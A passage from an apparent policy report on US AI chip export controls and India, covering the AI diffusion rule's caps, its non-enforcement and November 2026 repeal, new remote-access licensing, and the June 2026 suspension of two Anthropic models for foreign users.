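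Indian companies could also have rented computing power. Validated cloud companies could let an Indian company run AI models on their chips, but they needed BIS's permission to let it train the most powerful closed models. The Secretariat's *Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules* describes a "blanket ban" on Tier 2 companies using computing capacity from Tier 1 providers, which is much broader than the actual restriction.

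The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Weights are the numerical values that a model learns in training, and anyone running a copy of the model needs them. According to Winter-Levy, no model had reached that threshold in January 2025. BIS would presumptively refuse a licence to send such weights to an Indian company. Models with published weights were exempt, as were closed models no more capable than the best published one. A validated Indian company could therefore have owned 320,000 H100 equivalents and still needed BIS's permission to train a model above the threshold on them.

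### Which Indian plans would have fitted

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's programme to provide computing power to researchers and start-ups. Grover (2025), in *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India*, gives its initial target as 10,000 GPUs, and Sahu and Rao put its plans at 10,000 to 18,000. If all of these were H100s imported after the rule took effect, they would have used between 20 and 36 per cent of the cap. The mission might not have needed the cap, because ten separately owned companies buying on its behalf could together have imported 17,000 H100s a year as small orders.

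If the mission had used the cap for 18,000 H100s, there would have been room for about 31,900 more. A private data centre with 30,000 H100s would have fitted, provided no other buyer used that room first, but 30,000 B200s would have exceeded it because they equal about 69,000 H100s.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have matched xAI's Colossus, which Sahu and Rao describe as the largest public AI cluster of the time. An Indian company could not have bought that many even under a doubled cap, which would have had room for only about 81,800 after the mission's purchases. It would have needed to become a national validated end user, and could then have reached 100,000 around the end of 2025. An American cloud company could have built the same data centre in India only if it had about 1.4 million H100 equivalents worldwide, since 100,000 is 7 per cent of that.

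Grover concluded that the cap would not affect India, whereas the semiconductor executive expected India to exceed it soon. Both could have been right, since Grover was writing about the government's programme, for which the cap was generous, and the executive about commercial demand, for which it was tight. An Indian company that outgrew the cap would probably have depended on an agreement between the two governments.

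### Why India was in Tier 2

The White House described Tier 1 as places with strong technology protection and interests aligned with those of the United States. Neither its fact sheet nor BIS's press release mentions India. Analysts cited by Tufts University attributed India's placement in Tier 2 to its ties with Moscow and a perception that its technology regulation was weaker. Ties with Moscow can't fully explain the placement, because Israel, Singapore and 19 of NATO's 32 members were also in Tier 2.

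There was already evidence of American AI chips going from India to Russia. In *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) used commercial trade data to identify 1,111 Dell servers that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, exported to Russia between April and August 2024. TechSpot's summary of the Bloomberg investigation reports that the 998 servers with available specifications contained Nvidia H100s. Each server of this model normally holds eight GPUs, so together they would contain about 8,000 H100s, or 16 per cent of the later cap on India. The exports were legal under Indian trade rules, but US controls on Russia also cover American technology re-exported from third countries.

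The US sanctioned 19 Indian companies over Russia three days after the story appeared, so American officials knew about the wider problem when they were finishing the AI diffusion rule. It is unclear whether the servers influenced India's placement. The analysts cited India's ties with Moscow in general, and BIS did not publicly connect the shipments to the tiers. Sahu and Rao mention re-exports to Russia only as a possible cause of further restrictions on India.

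### The dispute over the rule

Supporters of the rule could answer the complaint that India was not a centre of chip smuggling to China by saying that it might become one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that smuggling shifts in response to export controls. After the United States restricted exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and new controls there might push it "perhaps to India". A worldwide rule would close off the next route in advance, but only by also restricting countries that have done nothing wrong.

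The rule would also have given Washington leverage. Winter-Levy cites G42, an Emirati technology company that sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. That deal took months to negotiate, and BIS hoped to get similar security commitments from many companies through a standard procedure. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, publicly supported the approach, while Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against it.

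Indian critics took the ranking as an insult. The Secretariat found it ironic that an iCET partner was in Tier 2. Shekhar, who works on responsible AI at NASSCOM, India's software industry association, would accept controls on countries that help China or Russia get around US restrictions if the US government had evidence and not just speculation. Shekhar saw no such justification for restricting India, a member of the Quad, its security grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia. Shekhar's essay does not discuss the servers that went to Russia, which are evidence of this kind, although they involve one company and not Indian policy.

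Industry also objected to the paperwork. Ajai Chowdhry, a co-founder of the technology company HCL, said the rule "brings us back to the old licensing regime", according to Digital Terminal's *Navigating AI Export Controls*. Sahu and Rao expected smaller Indian data-centre operators to struggle with the security standards and thought long-term planning would be difficult because the rule set no limits beyond 2027.

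It is less certain whether the rule would have driven India to other suppliers. India's World argued that it forced countries like India to diversify, and Oracle and Nvidia warned that China would take over the market, but in January 2025 China had little to sell. Winter-Levy wrote that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* put Huawei at least one or two generations behind Nvidia. CSIS was more worried about how Tier 2 countries would adapt over time. Sahu and Rao expected validated Indian companies to become more dependent on American technology, because switching later would be costly, and advised India to explore open chip designs in the long term.

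The Indian government had an opportunity to seek changes to the rule after Modi met Trump in February 2025. In their joint statement, the two leaders promised a roadmap for building more American AI infrastructure in India, which was hard to reconcile with a cap on the chips it would need. On 10 April, officials from both countries discussed the roadmap with companies, lawyers and researchers at a meeting organised by Carnegie India. Chaudhuri and Mohanty report that the predominant view in India was that the rule would hold back American investment in Indian data centres and the development of AI models there. Yet the participants generally agreed that the rule should be revised rather than scrapped, and accepted its aim of preventing chip trafficking. They wanted simpler requirements. The rule gave India, with 1.4 billion people, the same cap as Luxembourg, and they wanted caps to reflect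 a country's population, its use of AI and its friendliness to the United States.

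## The withdrawal of the AI diffusion rule and India's access to AI since May 2025

The companies and officials who met in April 2025 to discuss AI infrastructure in India mostly wanted BIS to revise the AI diffusion rule. A month later, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS stopped enforcing the rule, but it took another eighteen months to repeal it. Until then, the unenforced cap on India remained in the regulations. Indian companies could buy chips as freely as before the rule, but they did not know what would replace it.

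### Non-enforcement in May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the withdrawal of the AI diffusion rule in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS said it would publish a regulation to repeal the rule and would issue a replacement later. One of its objections was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Indian critics had made the same complaint, although BIS did not mention India.

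In the PDF version of the release, dated 12 May, the Commerce Department "initiated" a rescission of the rule, while in the web version of 13 May it "announced" one. Neither version repealed the rule, because BIS had to publish a new regulation to remove it from the Code of Federal Regulations. An exporter that shipped a large order to India without a licence was therefore relying on BIS's enforcement policy, which was easier to change than the regulation.

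The policy also created confusion about Chinese-owned buyers. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company was in India. The AI diffusion rule had folded this requirement for the most powerful chips into a worldwide licence requirement, so some exporters wondered whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had stopped enforcing both. BIS confirmed a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the older requirement still applied. Sellers therefore needed a licence to supply the Indian subsidiary of a Chinese company, but not to supply an Indian-owned data centre.

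### The abandoned replacement and the GAO decision

The Commerce Department sent a draft replacement to other agencies in February 2026. It would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Freifeld of Reuters reported that, under the conditions being considered, a foreign company wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from its government. For 200,000 or more, its country might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

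This approach dropped the three tiers but could still have been stricter for a medium-sized Indian project. Under the AI diffusion rule, a company could have bought 30,000 H100s with an ordinary licence if there was room under India's cap. Under the draft, it might have had to wait for New Delhi and Washington to agree on assurances.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to promote American AI while protecting national security. A week earlier the department had ruled out a return to the AI diffusion rule. It said officials were discussing how to formalise the approach used for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States as part of deals for chips.

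Meanwhile, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was considering whether BIS could set a regulation aside by press release. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of the GAO before the rule takes effect. Congress can then reject it through a fast procedure. The Commerce Department argued that its press release was only the first step towards a repeal and so was not yet a rule.

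In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, the GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not final, since the department had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. But it found that the order not to enforce the AI diffusion rule was final and was itself a rule. The order applied to everyone that rule covered, set policy for the future and was not a draft open for comment. The act exempts internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders, but this order suspended licensing and reporting requirements for private companies. The department should therefore have sent it to Congress.

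The GAO cannot compel an agency to follow its decisions, and this one did not restore the cap. On 31 May, BIS still described its non-enforcement policy as current.

### The repeal of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed most of the framework on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, which was the legal basis for India's cap, and the control on the weights of advanced AI models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept both a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on certain chips made abroad with American technology. An AI chip made in Taiwan can thus still be subject to US rules when an Indian company buys it.

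The table shows the position of an Indian-owned company with no prohibited customers or uses.

| Period | Licence to buy AI chips for use in India |
|---|---|
| Before the AI diffusion rule | Not needed |
| Under the rule as written | Needed above about 1,700 H100 equivalents a year |
| May 2025 to November 2026 | Needed on paper, but BIS did not enforce the requirement |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Not needed |

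BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns or are under an arms embargo. It then extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw an unacceptable risk that buyers would divert chips. It did not add India, even though an Indian drug company had sent servers to Russia in 2024.

India may gain from this. Jaishankar and Bean name Vietnam, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore as India's competitors for AI infrastructure, and three of those four are on the new list. A Singaporean cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an Indian company can import without one. India's advantage is smaller in attracting American companies, which can still send chips to their own data centres in the five countries without a licence if the exporter meets reporting conditions.

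India could lose this position quickly. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It might respond with import restrictions, new chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system. For India, a lower status could mean losing its place in the STA-1 group.

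The new rule also affects chip design. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre processors unless they can show otherwise by an accepted method. BIS restricted these methods for designers that are based, or have parent companies, in countries that need a licence for AI chips. Indian-owned designers working in India should keep the existing methods, but the Indian design office of a Chinese company could lose some.

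In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). Their role is awkward for India, whose Strategic Trade Dialogue was designed around access to the head of BIS.

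### What an Indian data centre must check

The main new control concerns renting AI chips remotely. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an AI chip could therefore rent one in another country.

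Now a seller needs a licence to supply AI chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

This is about 95 eight-chip servers. By Sahu and Rao's conversion, about 330 B200s would reach the same level. A data centre with 30,000 H100s would pass the threshold by renting just over 2.5 per cent of them to such customers.

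Suppose an Indian operator has 500 H100s in Mumbai and 500 in Chennai, and rents them all to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Bengaluru. The tenant counts because its ultimate parent is Chinese. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. BIS adds the two together only if the operator has networked them to share work and copy data as a single system, in which case the total of 15.8 million exceeds the threshold.

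The operator therefore has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, including any that reach its chips through a reseller, and keep checking after the chips arrive. If it buys chips for Indian customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, the operator or owner needs a licence for the change of use. BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses products for an online shop.

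Operators serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's assertions about the legality of past arrangements as contestable, so an operator with Chinese customers can't assume that its earlier contracts were lawful. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026) reports that within a week of the rule taking effect, chip sellers were warning "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, against serving Chinese customers. Indian operators with no such customers mostly face extra paperwork.

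### Whether Indian companies are short of chips

Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability* gives a much less favourable account of India's position. Published after Secretary of State Marco Rubio visited New Delhi in 2026, it argues that the Trump administration replaced the tiers with an ad hoc review of each licence and that Indian firms are "starving for compute access".

The first part of this claim is wrong for most Indian purchases of AI chips. Ordinary Indian buyers did not need a licence for these chips in 2026, so they could not have been waiting for BIS to review one. The claim is more accurate for countries that did need licences, including the Gulf states with which Washington negotiated individual deals. It may also be true of other controlled goods that India buys, such as infrared cameras and parts for spacecraft.

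The state of BIS is a concern for those goods. Just Security reports that the agency lost 20 per cent of its employees in a year and that Kessler personally controlled much of the licensing, without published criteria. Semiconductor associations complained that approvals that once took weeks were taking months. These delays would affect AI chips for India only if Washington imposed a new licence requirement, but an Indian company planning a data centre several years ahead has to consider that possibility.

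The second part of the claim is harder to judge. Just Security gives no figures for chip shipments to India or for orders that BIS delayed. Large investments by American companies suggest that they, at least, expect to be able to bring in chips. Jaishankar and Bean list these projects:

| Investor | Project in India |
|---|---|
| Google | $15 billion for a one-gigawatt AI centre in Visakhapatnam |
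| Microsoft | $17.5 billion over four years, including a large data centre in Hyderabad |
| Amazon Web Services | a further $35 billion for AI infrastructure by 2030 |
| Meta and Reliance | a 186-megawatt data centre in Gujarat |

The Google project shows how much the withdrawal of the diffusion rule could matter. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, so a gigawatt could power about 700,000 of them. Under the AI diffusion rule, Google could have placed that many in India as a universal validated end user only if it had the equivalent of 10 million H100s worldwide. The actual number of chips in the project will depend on which ones Google installs and how much of the power it uses for AI.

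Investment plans do not show how many chips have reached India, however. Google had only broken ground by June 2026, and the money also pays for land, buildings and electricity. An American company's data centre does not guarantee affordable computing for Indian start-ups either. Indian firms could well be short of chips for reasons largely unrelated to US licensing, such as the worldwide semiconductor shortage, import duties and India's slow import approvals. The available evidence does not show that export controls were the main cause of any shortage in India.

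### US–India commitments on chips

The two governments had promised to increase this trade. In February 2025, Trump and Modi promised under TRUST to produce an AI infrastructure roadmap by the end of the year that would identify obstacles to financing, building, powering and connecting large projects. Jaishankar and Bean, writing in June 2026, mentioned this commitment but no finished roadmap. The companies were going ahead anyway, helped by a 21-year tax break for data centres that India had announced in February 2026.

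That same month the governments agreed on a framework for an interim trade deal. They would "significantly increase" trade in GPUs and other data-centre goods, according to the *United States India Joint Statement* (2026) published by India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry. India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American products over five years, including energy, aircraft, precious metals, technology and coking coal. The governments did not say how much of this India would spend on chips.

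In the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), the two countries promised only to cooperate on export controls, as part of a wider effort to align their economic security policies and respond to the "non-market policies of third parties". This could mean tighter Indian controls on re-exports as easily as looser American controls. The United States did not promise to keep chips for India free of licences. The notice of the Commerce Department's draft on worldwide permits appeared on a government website less than three weeks after the joint statement.

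India made the more specific commitment when it agreed to end import licensing procedures that delay or limit sales of American information technology (Aryan 2026, Business Standard). An Indian buyer who already needs no American licence for a GPU may benefit more from faster Indian approval than from further talks about US controls. But in June, Jaishankar and Bean still listed slow Indian approvals among the obstacles.

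India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, and signed an AI Opportunity Partnership with the United States in February.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

A US restriction on models, rather than chips, interrupted India's access to American AI in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department issued the order using national security export controls, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

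The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government had not singled out India, but India's standing as a trusted partner did not protect it. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

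Earlier in June, India had joined a select group of countries with access to Claude Mythos Preview, as The Wire noted. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so Indian users should have kept access to the preview version, but they lost the newer models. This was the background to India's request that month for assurances against sudden cut-offs.

The November repeal offers no such assurance. BIS removed the control on exporting model weights, but Indian customers had been using Anthropic's models over the internet without receiving the weights. BIS had long held that letting foreigners use hosted software was generally not an export if they could not download it. The June order showed that the government was prepared to restrict such access anyway, even while BIS was not enforcing the AI diffusion rule.

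In India, the suspension strengthened the argument for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing that a foreign government cannot switch off. Aakrit Vaish, founder of the Indian AI venture platform Activate, told TechCrunch that "it completely changes things", in remarks The Crossbill reproduced. *As Anthropic suspends access to new models, India debates its AI future* (Singh, 2026) describes the suspension as reopening an old debate about whether such a large market could depend on foreign technology.

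Some Indian defence technology firms were already preparing for hardware restrictions by building specialised models and "chip-agnostic" software, which can run on older or Indian-made processors, according to an essay in Just Security. Nvidia's chips normally tie users to Nvidia's software, so portable code makes it easier to change suppliers. The essay names no companies and gives no measure of how common this work is. It attributes the work partly to unpredictable US controls and partly to the Indian government's wish for domestic technology, though high chip prices would give companies the same incentive.

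The essay also warns that this shift could make it harder for Indian and American drones to operate together. Portability alone would not cause this, since chip-agnostic software can still run on American chips. The risk would be greater if Indian firms designed their systems only for domestic processors or used data formats that American systems could not read. For now, portable software lets them keep buying from Nvidia while limiting the damage if Washington changes the rules again. It would not have helped an Indian customer who needed Fable 5 in June, because that customer would have needed another model that could do the same work.
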